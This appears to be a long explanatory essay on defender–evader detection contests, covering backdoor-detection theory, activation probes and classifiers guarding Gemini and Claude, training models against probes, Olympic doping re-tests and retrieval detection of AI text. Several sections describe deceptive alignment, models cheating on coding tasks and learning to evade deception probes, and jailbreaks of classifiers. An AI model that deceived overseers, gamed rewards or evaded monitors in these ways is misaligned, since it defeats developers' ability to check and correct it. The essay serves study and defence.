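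Whether the defender can win depends mainly on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The one-code locks have a VC dimension of 1 because some lock in the class opens for 123 and another doesn't, but no lock opens for both 123 and 742.

Now suppose the class also includes, for every set of codes, a lock that opens for exactly those codes, so its VC dimension is 1,000. The evader can toss a coin for each code to decide whether the original lock opens for it, and later reverse the answer for the trigger alone. The altered lock still looks like the result of 1,000 coin tosses, so the defender can't do better than guess, even with unlimited time and computing.

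With unlimited computing power, the best defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to *d*ε, where *d* is the VC dimension of the function class, until it reaches 50%. The defender can therefore be confident of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. In an inflexible class, a function that differs from the original in just the right place must be unusual, and the defender can recognise it by comparing it with more normal functions.

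In the proof, the defender ignores the function's answer on the suspect input and tries to predict it from the function's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs. That sample is small enough that it will probably miss every input the evader changed. Because any one prediction may be wrong, he repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the result differs from the function's actual answer, he says the input is the trigger.

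For the one-code locks, each sample has about 100 codes, and usually none of them opens the lock. The defender therefore predicts that the suspect code won't open it either. If the code does open it, he has found the trigger. With enough votes, the general proof guarantees that he wins at least about 97% of the time, slightly less than the simple rule achieves.

### When the defender runs out of computing time

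The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time, so a real defender needs a faster one. A class is efficiently learnable if a reasonably fast algorithm can approximate any function in it well from random examples. The defender can use this algorithm to make his predictions, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided that the evader can change only a small enough share of the answers.

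Defence can even be easier than learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input, one after another, until it reaches an endpoint that gives the answer. Suppose that a tree has at most 1,000 endpoints and that all inputs are equally likely. About one input in a million reaches a given endpoint 20 tests deep, so fewer than one in 1,000 reach any endpoint at that depth or below. If the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in a trillion, the trigger must reach an endpoint at least that deep in either the original tree or the backdoored one, and it rarely does so in the original. The defender can therefore count the tests and flag any input that needs 20 or more. This requires running the tree only once, which is far faster than learning it.

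The defence fails for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which can represent almost any program that runs in a reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues show that the evader can change the program's answer on the trigger alone and then obfuscate the program. Obfuscation is a cryptographic technique that rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, so that nobody can efficiently tell it apart from other obfuscated programs of the same size with the same behaviour. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an efficient defender can then do barely better than guess, even with the whole program and the trigger.

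A defender with unlimited computing would win this game almost every time. Suppose inputs are 100 bits long and a million bits are enough to describe any program in the class. The VC dimension *d* is then at most a million, and the evader has changed only a fraction ε = 2^−100 of the answers, so *d*ε is less than 10^−24. The program contains all the information the defender needs, but a defender with limited computing can't extract it in any realistic amount of time. Waiting a few years would help him only if someone broke the underlying cryptography.

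Knowing how the model was made would help the defender. The evader builds the backdoor from a secret key, and a defender who had that key could easily detect the trigger. Defenders also did better with information about where the model came from in the Anthropic audit and in the comparisons with original weights.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to behave differently otherwise. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because nobody draws the trigger at random in deceptive alignment, so the assumption that makes defence possible may not hold. A defence that learns a more "normal" version of the model may also fail, because ordinary learning produced the problem. They have more hope for methods that examine how the model reached its answer, such as counting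 a decision tree's questions. Probes that read a model's internal states work on the same principle.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't find a backdoor may still be able to make it useless. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one method, which adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. This stops a backdoor that relies on a tiny change to the input, because the noise swamps the change.

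The order of moves matters a great deal for this method. If the evader knows how much noise the defender will add, he can design a backdoor that responds only to larger changes to the input. If the defender chooses the amount after receiving the model, the evader has to guess it. But the defender doesn't know how large a change the backdoor uses, and too much noise spoils the model's answers to ordinary inputs. Further training is less promising, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an evader can build a network that stays exactly the same under the standard training method, however long the defender continues it.

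Goldwasser and three colleagues took a different approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). It uses random self-reducibility, a property of functions whose value at one input can be calculated from their values at other, randomly chosen inputs. The defender never runs the model on the suspect input, so it doesn't matter whether that input is a trigger.

Suppose the correct function multiplies a number by 5 and takes the remainder after division by 101. For the input 40, the correct answer is 99, because 200 − 101 = 99. An evader has altered the model so that it outputs 0 for 40 and the correct answer for every other input. The defender picks a random number, say 73, and adds it to 40, which gives 113, or 12 after subtracting 101. He runs the model on 12 and 73 and gets 60 and 62. Subtracting 62 from 60 gives −2, and adding 101 gives 99, the correct answer for 40. He would have followed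 the same steps if nobody had tampered with the model.

The method goes wrong only if one of the two questions is 40, which happens for two of the 101 possible random numbers. The defender can repeat the method with new random numbers and take the most common answer. As in the two-feature game, the defender wins by making a random choice that the evader can't see. The evader finished the model before the defender drew the number, so he couldn't have known which inputs to corrupt.

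This works because the function is linear. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* extends the idea to functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and to some that a few simple patterns largely describe. Nobody has shown that a language model's task has this kind of structure, and the researchers present their results as preliminary evidence. They treat the model as a black box, and suggest that a defender who also used the weights might do more. The TrojAI report cites this work as evidence that removing backdoors could be practical even without perfect detection, and the programme gave more attention to removal in its later stages.

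*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) addresses more generally when a defence exists. It describes a contest between Alice, who may have built a model, and Bob, who has to use it, and proves that every learning task allows at least one of three outcomes. Alice may be able to plant a watermark that Bob can't remove. A watermark here is a hidden behaviour in the model that lets her prove she made it, so it is technically much like a backdoor. Bob may instead have a defence against Alice's misleading inputs. If neither is possible, there must be a transferable attack, meaning inputs that look ordinary to Bob but mislead any model he could efficiently build, including one he trained himself.

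The theorem doesn't determine which outcome applies to a particular model, and a task may allow more than one. It does show that the absence of watermarks would not guarantee a defence. If the VC dimension is bounded, Bob has a defence even if Alice has unlimited computing power. Transferable attacks can exist only for computationally complex tasks. On such a task, Bob can have the model, the suspicious input and the last move and still be unable to work out the right answer in time. Moving last then gives him no advantage, because he can't compute what the model and the input would, in principle, allow him to know.

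## Activation probes in deployed models

A company that runs a language model can inspect the model while it handles each request. To produce its reply, the model calculates thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token in the conversation. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. Google and Anthropic use probes to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks or weapons.

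A user can evade a probe by wording a harmful request so that the probe doesn't flag it. The model itself can also evade the probe if training changes it so that the probe no longer recognises bad behaviour. The company deploying the model has most of the advantages over the user, but it can lose its advantages over the model if it uses the probe's output in training.

### How a probe works

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the score is

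*s* = *b* + (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)/*n*,

where *x*₁ is the list of activations for the first token, *w* is the list of weights, *w*·*x*₁ is their weighted sum, and *b* is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, and the probe flags the prompt if that number exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a model has only three activations per token, and the probe's weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, with *b* = −1. A prompt has two tokens, with activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). Their weighted sums are 3 and 0, which average 1.5. Adding *b* gives *s* = 0.5, and the final number is 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the prompt.

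To train a probe, developers run the model on prompts labelled harmful or harmless and record the activations. A program then adjusts the probe's weights and constant, without changing the model, until harmful prompts score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0.

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has to calculate anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have raised running costs by about 25%. A company can therefore run a probe on all its traffic and save slower classifiers for suspicious cases.

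### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

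The table compares the probe the researchers selected for further tests with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when asked to judge the prompts.

| Test | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
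| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-team attacks missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks because it averages token scores over the whole prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 899,900 tokens score −1 each, the average is almost exactly −1. The selected probe averages the scores in every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average.

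Using the highest result can cause false positives, especially on long prompts, where more positions could set off the probe. If each of 900,000 positions independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, an innocent prompt would have a 59% chance of being flagged. One design that reacted to the most suspicious tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and the selected probe was trained only on short prompts.

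Even the selected probe would flag about 7,000 of every million ordinary short prompts, too many to refuse outright. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade with two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 8% of prompts sent to Flash, the cascade beat both the probe alone and Flash alone on a measure that counted false flags on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Another setting still beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

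### Anthropic's two-stage system

Cunningham and colleagues built their system to stop Claude from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe uses activations from every layer and scores the conversation as Claude writes, so the system can stop a reply partway through. The score is a running average over recent tokens, which prevents one odd word from triggering the system.

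If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads both the request and the reply. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. If the probe scores an exchange at 3 and the classifier scores it at −1, the final score is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 1 = 1.2, so a high score from one can outweigh a slightly negative score from the other.

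The researchers ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, which it would have refused. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been genuine attacks, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%. Because the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself, the company can set its threshold low and catch more attacks without annoying many users.

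The researchers also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. The table compares the system with three earlier designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
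| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The original 2025 system added 23.7%.

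The evidence that the probe also makes the system more secure is weaker. If the system with the probe were as vulnerable as the cascade without one, testers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. The results show that the probe made the system about eight times cheaper with no obvious loss of security. In 1,736 hours of work, testers found no single attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

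Later testers have kept finding weaknesses. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, concludes that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. In October, Anthropic announced that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bug bounties run between April and September 2026. The comparison covered three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons.

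### What the company controls

An attacker who optimises against a fixed probe can evade it, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The company's main protection is therefore that it controls what users learn about the probe and how long each version stays in use.

Users never see the probe's score. They can infer from a refusal that the system flagged the exchange, but not how close it was to the threshold or which stage flagged it. A user of Claude can test a request only by sending it to Anthropic, whereas a student can buy access to Pangram and test an essay in private. The user also can't calculate the activations, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model faces none of these obstacles and can run it without a probe.

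Retries also leave a record of refused queries. When Cunningham and colleagues counted red-team attempts, they included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a threshold 100 times the refusal rate in ordinary traffic. Someone who keeps testing the system should therefore be easy to notice unless they spread their attempts over many accounts.

Disguise can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science using two jailbreaks that had worked against the previous generation. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that an evader may find a disguise that does less damage.

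The company can also replace the probe quickly. A linear probe on the 27-billion-parameter model in the cost example has about 188,000 weights, so retraining takes hours at most once the developers have labelled examples and recorded the activations. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs 100 times from random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate set of prompts. They also had an automated system try about 2,500 designs, and this search closed roughly half the gap between their starting design and the best performance they thought possible.

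Collecting examples of a new attack may take longer than training a probe on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one solution, in which developers write rules for what the model may and may not discuss and have a language model generate examples from them. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate more examples. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied probes for spam and dishonesty. They found that with very few examples of the target behaviour, adding many ordinary examples generally worked better than using equal numbers of each.

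Probes need some retraining even when no one is trying to evade them. Companies often update a model but leave its probe unchanged, and the old probe's weights may no longer fit the new model's activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines this problem across 12 kinds of update. Smaller technical changes matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that developers can safely train a probe on prompts at one numerical precision and use it at another.

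### Running several detectors at once

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second detector adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

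Anthropic attributes this to the probe's access to Claude's internal states, which it says are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than Claude's output. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* gives some reason for doubt. It tested probes that detect bias, flattery and deliberate underperformance after removing the tokens that openly revealed the behaviour, such as those in the model's written reasoning. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the setting. So a probe may get much of its information from clues that a careful reader could also find in the text. It can still complement a text classifier, but access to activations doesn't guarantee that it detects hidden intentions.

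Whoever controls a detector must also keep it switched on, because even a better probe can't catch anything while it is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on some contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the traffic came from about 50,000 people and was labeled as internal use.

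False positives especially affect people with legitimate reasons to ask dangerous-sounding questions. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the company's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and some other security work. Anthropic offers verified professionals less restrictive classifiers. This reduces false positives without loosening the rules for everyone, but an evader who gets through verification also faces a weaker detector.

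### Training a model on a detector's output

Developers could also use a probe to train the model. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If developers subtract points whenever a deception probe flags an attempt, training should make deception rarer, but it could also favour deception that the probe misses. Critics call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

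A model in training is better placed to evade detection than a user is, even if it doesn't intend to. Training involves trying an enormous number of variations and scoring each one, while a user gets only a yes or no and risks losing his account.

The main objection to training against a probe is that developers can no longer rely on it to check the result. Suppose a model cheats on 20 of 100 programming tasks and a probe catches 18 of these cases. After the model is trained against the probe, the probe flags none. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may now cheat in ways that the probe misses, and developers can't tell which from the probe alone. A second probe, kept out of training, might still flag 15 cases and reveal the problem. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses this arrangement, training a small language model against one set of probes and testing it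 with another.

The argument for training against probes is that developers always train on imperfect measures, and a probe might detect a bad reason behind a good-looking answer. Developers can't observe good intentions directly, so they reward answers that look good to people or to another model, and training can exploit those measures too. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts that training on such measures partly rewards hidden misbehaviour, but tentatively recommends being more open to such training because it can also produce the desired behaviour.

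*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* reviews experiments in which training models against probes worked. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. Training produced honest models when it included a large enough penalty from the probe and another for straying too far from the original model. These models passed the tests as often as models that had never had a reason to cheat. Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward a model for correcting or withdrawing false statements. They calculated the rewards by running the probes on a copy of the original model that training could not change. Together with its probes, the trained model was 58% less likely to make things up, and the probes still worked on it.

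Gupta and Jenner got a much worse result when they rewarded a model specifically for producing harmful text that a probe missed. The model learned to evade some of the probes. The review attributes the difference to the options each model had. A model can easily learn to admit that it doesn't know something, but Gupta and Jenner's model had no honest way to earn a high reward. On this view, training against a probe is most dangerous on tasks where the model can't easily find good behaviour, which are also the tasks where developers most need a reliable check.

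A probe can lose accuracy even if the model is never trained against it. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on tasks that rewarded cheating, with no penalty from a probe, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained afterwards on examples from the same task had an AUC of 1.00. The defender could therefore recover by changing the detector last, but this required labels identifying the dishonest answers, and developers don't have those labels if they don't know that a model is cheating.

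The review's main condition is that developers keep some measures out of training, and that these don't share the weaknesses of the measures used in training. Developers can train the reserved probes on different data or different layers. But two probes may still miss the same behaviour, or training that targets one may make both less accurate. Developers therefore need to test whether a reserved probe is independent of those used in training.

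Developers also have to limit how often they act on the reserved probe's results. Suppose every model they train is dishonest and has an independent 10% chance of passing the probe. If they discard each model that fails and train another, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten passes. This gives the evader repeated attempts, even though the probe never contributed to a training score.

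## Stored samples tested again years later

Most detectors test an item once, soon after it arrives. A defender who keeps the item can test it again years later with a better detector, and then moves last in all three senses because the evader can no longer change the item.

Sport has the longest record of re-testing. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored athletes' samples from its Games since Athens in 2004. Anti-doping authorities can bring a case on a stored sample for up to ten years, or eight if they collected it before 2015.

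### Beijing, London and Rio

Laboratories test for steroids by looking in urine for metabolites, the substances that the body breaks a steroid down into. An athlete can try to pass the test by stopping the steroid early enough that the metabolites the laboratory knows about are gone by the day of the test. After the 2012 Games, laboratories adopted a test for metabolites that stay in the body longer, and it also worked on urine already in storage.

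The table combines figures from IOC (2017), the IOC's *Anti-doping rule violations during or after the Games* (2019) and *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) by the International Testing Agency (ITA), which took over the re-testing in 2018.

| Games | Tests at the time | Violations found at the time | Samples re-tested | Further violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 7 | 1,053 | 65 |
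| London 2012 | 5,000 | 9 | 2,727 | 73 |

Re-testing found 138 violations, while testing during the two Games had found 16. Of the 65 Beijing cases found by re-testing, only five came from a round in 2009, and the other 60 came from the round that began before the 2016 Rio Games. The figures don't show how common doping was among all athletes, because officials chose samples partly by the risk of doping in each sport and country.

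The original results were misleading because many athletes had been using drugs that the tests of the time could not find. Wassong (2026) recounts in *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees* that statistics from 2013 showed 23 positive tests for Athens, 14 for Beijing and 11 for London, including the few re-tests done by then. The decline was publicly taken as evidence that doping was coming under control.

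Re-tests caught more medallists in weightlifting than in any other sport. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* (Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) reports that re-tests of samples from the two Games caught 61 lifters, 34 of them medallists. In one men's event in London, all three medallists and three others in the top ten failed. Two steroids accounted for 58 of the 61 cases.

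*Analysis of Anti‑Doping Rule Violations That Have Impacted Medal Results* (2021) finds that doping violations affected 134 medals at the Summer Games from 1968 to 2012. Officials identified only 26% of these violations during the Games concerned, while re-tests accounted for 57%. The re-test cases took an average of 6.8 years to announce. Even then, the IOC does not reallocate a medal until the athlete has exhausted every appeal.

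For the London Olympics, the IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. The second number is larger because when a winner is disqualified, the runner-up can get the gold, the third-placed athlete the silver and the fourth-placed athlete the bronze.

Re-testing the Rio samples produced far fewer positives. ITA (2026) reported in January that the programme was nearly complete, with ten positive tests. When it launched the programme, ITA (2023) pointed out that the laboratory in Rio already had the test responsible for most of the London cases. This is the most likely reason for the difference, since re-testing adds little when detection has barely improved. Some dopers were also missing from Rio because the earlier re-tests had led to the suspension of 41 athletes who were eligible to compete there.

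In one of the Rio cases, the verdict came close to the limit. The wrestler Soslan Daurov gave a sample on 12 August 2016, and the ITA reports that a sports court ruled against him on 18 September 2026. He lost his 15th place.

### What re-testing can't do for sport

Each test uses up some of a stored urine sample. The IOC said in 2017 that it preferred not to re-test a sample until a new method made it worthwhile, and that it wanted to keep many London samples until near the eight-year limit in case better tests appeared. Waiting allows for better tests but leaves a doper competing for longer. A university doesn't face this choice with an essay, because testing a text doesn't use it up.

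Athletes also seem to discount distant punishment. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime*, a study of German cyclists and track and field athletes, cites a finding that athletes consider later re-testing half as strong a deterrent as the risk of being caught soon after giving a sample. On that basis, a 40% chance of being caught years later would deter them about as much as a 20% chance of being caught within weeks.

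The defender also has to act on what he finds, and a better laboratory cannot fix a failure to do so. According to Kolliari-Turner and colleagues, an independent investigation concluded that weightlifting's international federation had not properly pursued positive tests from 21 Turkish lifters, who continued to compete and win medals.

### Searching a provider's stored outputs

The provider of a language model can store everything the model writes and later check whether a suspect text matches any of it. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, after building a paraphrasing model that defeated the detectors of the time.

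Their detector finds the stored output most similar to the suspect text and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. They tried two search methods. One compares numerical summaries of meaning. The other, BM25, looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. The detector then scores the word overlap between the suspect text and the best BM25 match. If the two texts have 200 words each and share 120, the score is 0.6.

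The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for answers of about 300 tokens by GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. The database held about 46,000 outputs, most of them from ChatGPT users.

| Detector | Original answers | After heavy paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| "Green list" watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| Stored outputs, searched by meaning | 100% | 84.8% |
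| Stored outputs, searched by words | 100% | 97.5% |

A paraphrase has to keep the original's content to be useful to the evader, so it still resembles the stored copy. The limit on detection that Sadasivan and colleagues proved doesn't apply here, because it concerns detectors that use only the text. Even if a model wrote exactly as people do, its provider could still search the stored outputs for a match.

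A real provider would have far more than 46,000 outputs, and in a larger database, more of them will resemble human writing by chance. Krishna and colleagues therefore tested databases of up to 15 million outputs. With book passages, word search found 98.3% of paraphrases in a database of one million outputs and 97.3% in one of 15 million. With Wikipedia-style text, the rate fell from 90.0% to 80.4%.

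They estimated that ChatGPT was receiving two billion visits a month, enough to fill a database about 130 times larger than their biggest. If detection of Wikipedia-style text kept falling at the same rate each time the database grew by a given factor, it would be about 63% after one month of storage. That is a crude extrapolation from a basic search method, and the results for book passages suggest a much smaller loss. A teacher could also limit the search to the weeks when students were working on the assignment. Storage would be cheap, at about five terabytes a month.

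The search found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when given only 20 tokens of text. Its detection rate rose with longer text and levelled off at around 50 tokens.

Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text only once, without using the detector's verdicts. A later paper, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, reports that five successive rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of retrieval by 75%, but that nobody knows whether those texts kept their meaning. Losing the meaning would have ruined what the evader wanted to pass off. If the meaning survived, the provider might still find the match years later by running a better search program on the same stored outputs.

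A provider can search only its own records, so the method misses evaders who use another company's model or run an open-weight model on their own computers. It can also wrongly flag human writing. Models sometimes reproduce famous human texts word for word, and Krishna and colleagues suggest checking for these by searching the training data too. It is harder to avoid flagging a student who writes an essay and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, because the chatbot's reply is almost identical to the student's own work. Storing the user's request alongside the reply would let the provider recognise this, but it would intrude further on users' privacy.

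### Running new classifiers over old texts

A university has no access to a chatbot's records, but it can keep its students' essays and run newer classifiers on them. This would have helped in the spring of 2026, when Pangram missed most of the GPT-5.4 abstracts in Ren and colleagues' test until its update in May. An essay that passed in March might not have passed in June, when the student could no longer do anything about it. Watermarked text can also be tested later if the company keeps its old keys.

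Karr and colleagues' study of scientific abstracts includes a small re-scan of this kind. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original abstracts from 2023–2025 and none of the 321 control abstracts from 2013–2015. Its false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, which would account for three of the roughly 48 recent abstracts it flagged.

The share of flagged texts is not the share that involved AI, because the classifier also misses some. If *F* is the share flagged, *f* the false positive rate and *D* the detection rate, the estimated share is

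(*F* − *f*)/(*D* − *f*).

If *f* is zero, the estimate depends on how authors used the model. If a model wrote all the AI abstracts from scratch, *D* was about 97% in the same study, and the estimate is 15%. If authors only had a model polish their text, *D* was 64% for the older abstracts, and the estimate rises to 23%. A re-scan can therefore give a fair idea of how much AI text a body of work contains, assuming that the test model resembled the ones authors used.

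Accusing individual authors needs much better evidence. The control abstracts were a decade older than the rest, and Ren and colleagues' results suggest that false positives can rise as human writing changes.

Doping tests can provide stronger evidence than AI text classifiers because they can detect a physical trace of a banned drug, such as a metabolite of a synthetic steroid, whereas a classifier detects only a resemblance to AI-generated text. A watermark or a match in a provider's database is closer to the doping test's kind of evidence. Athletes can also ask a laboratory to test a second portion of the same sample, the B-sample, before the case goes ahead. Running the same text through the same classifier again would only repeat any mistake.

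Repeated scans also produce more false positives. Suppose a university keeps 100,000 human-written essays and scans them every year for ten years, each time with a new classifier that has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the classifiers' errors are independent, about 1,000 essays will be wrongly flagged at least once, compared with 100 after a single scan. The university could keep the total near 100 by setting each year's threshold for a rate of 0.01%, but it would then miss more AI text. Repetition also helps an evader who can retry without penalty, but here the defender makes the repeated attempts and innocent students are wrongly flagged as a result.

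### When a late verdict is useful

Re-testing works only if the item still exists, the defender can still reach the evader, and the verdict still matters when it comes.

All three conditions usually hold for a degree. The university can keep the thesis and knows who submitted it, and the graduate may rely on the degree for decades. The conditions also hold for a published paper, which stays available under its authors' names. A retraction ten years later can still stop other researchers from building on the paper.

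With logins, by contrast, re-testing would help only with accounts that a bot opened and the bot's owner still uses, because the website can close those. The website could keep a record of how a visitor moved the mouse and solved a CAPTCHA, and a later detector might recognise a bot from it. By then the bot has already copied the pages or used the stolen password, and its rented address doesn't identify its owner.

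Retesting does little against a fast-spreading fake, mostly because the result comes too late. Suppose a fabricated video gets half of its views on the first day and half of the remaining views on each day after that. A detector that recognises it after a week misses more than 99% of the views. Thousands of copies may survive to be tested, and a correction is still useful to historians and courts, but it can't undo the video's influence on an election. Late detection also doesn't deter the video's maker if he is anonymous.

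Peer reviews fall in between. A conference knows its reviewers and can keep their reviews, so it could bar someone years later for pasting in a chatbot's answer. But it could not easily repair the decision on the paper, because by then its authors would have published it elsewhere or given up. That is a reason to re-test stored reviews to deter cheating, while still relying on a detector that works before the decision.

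Even where all three conditions hold, the victims get back only part of what they lost. RNZ's *Tatyana Tomashova's silver medal in 'dirtiest' Olympic race annulled* (2024) reports that Tomashova was the fifth of 13 finalists in the women's 1,500 metres at London 2012 to receive a retroactive doping sanction, though such sanctions need not come from re-tests. Her result stood for twelve years, and rivals who move up after that long can receive a medal, but not the attention and sponsorship they would have had at the time.

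### Privacy, changing rules and time limits

A database of everything a chatbot has written would contain people's medical worries, legal problems and unfinished work. Even a detector that answers only yes or no could reveal some of this, since someone could submit a guess about a private matter and learn that a user had discussed it. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting queries, removing private details from the records and allowing only trusted users, such as teachers, to use the detector. These measures would also deny evaders the feedback they need to edit a text until it passes, and nobody outside the company could build a copy of the detector to practise on.

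Logged chatbot conversations could still be leaked or obtained through a court order. Evaders could erase the evidence if users were allowed to delete their conversations, but banning deletion would reduce everyone's privacy to help teachers catch some cheats. The EU's Code of Practice leaves such logging optional. Universities can more easily defend storing essays, since they already receive them and can keep them without knowing what students asked a chatbot.

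Rules may also change between the act and the verdict. Anti-doping authorities apply the rules from the time of the act. When ITA re-tested the London samples, it looked for substances that were banned in 2012, and the steroids it found in the Rio samples were on the 2016 list. A university could do the same if it kept a copy of each assignment's rules on AI with the essays. This would protect a student whose teacher had allowed chatbots for editing in 2024, even if the university banned them later. It would be harder to do where the old rule was vague. For example, "write this in your own words" leaves it unclear whether a student may use a grammar checker.

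The case for a time limit is that innocent people lose their evidence over time. A student accused within a month can show drafts and discuss the essay with an examiner. Ten years later the detector has improved, but the files may be gone and the student may remember little of the argument. Storing drafts and revision histories with the essay would help, and a university that didn't keep them would have reason to set a shorter limit.

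With a time limit, evaders also know how long they have to stay undetected. The sporting authorities accepted this when they set the limit at eight years and later raised it to ten. By April 2026, the International Testing Agency had found no violations from the Milano Cortina Winter Olympics, and it will keep those samples for up to ten years (ITA, 2026).

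## Randomised, hidden and quickly updated detectors

Re-testing is of little use to an airport, which has to stop attackers before they reach the terminal. A defender who must decide immediately can still make it harder for evaders to adapt to the detector by choosing checks at random, hiding how the detector works, watching for people probing it, or updating it soon after an attack succeeds.

### Random checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

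The police at Los Angeles International Airport don't have enough officers to check every road or enough dogs to patrol every terminal, and anybody can watch where they go. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), the police used to open one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order. An attacker who had worked out the order would have known which roads would be without a checkpoint on any future day.

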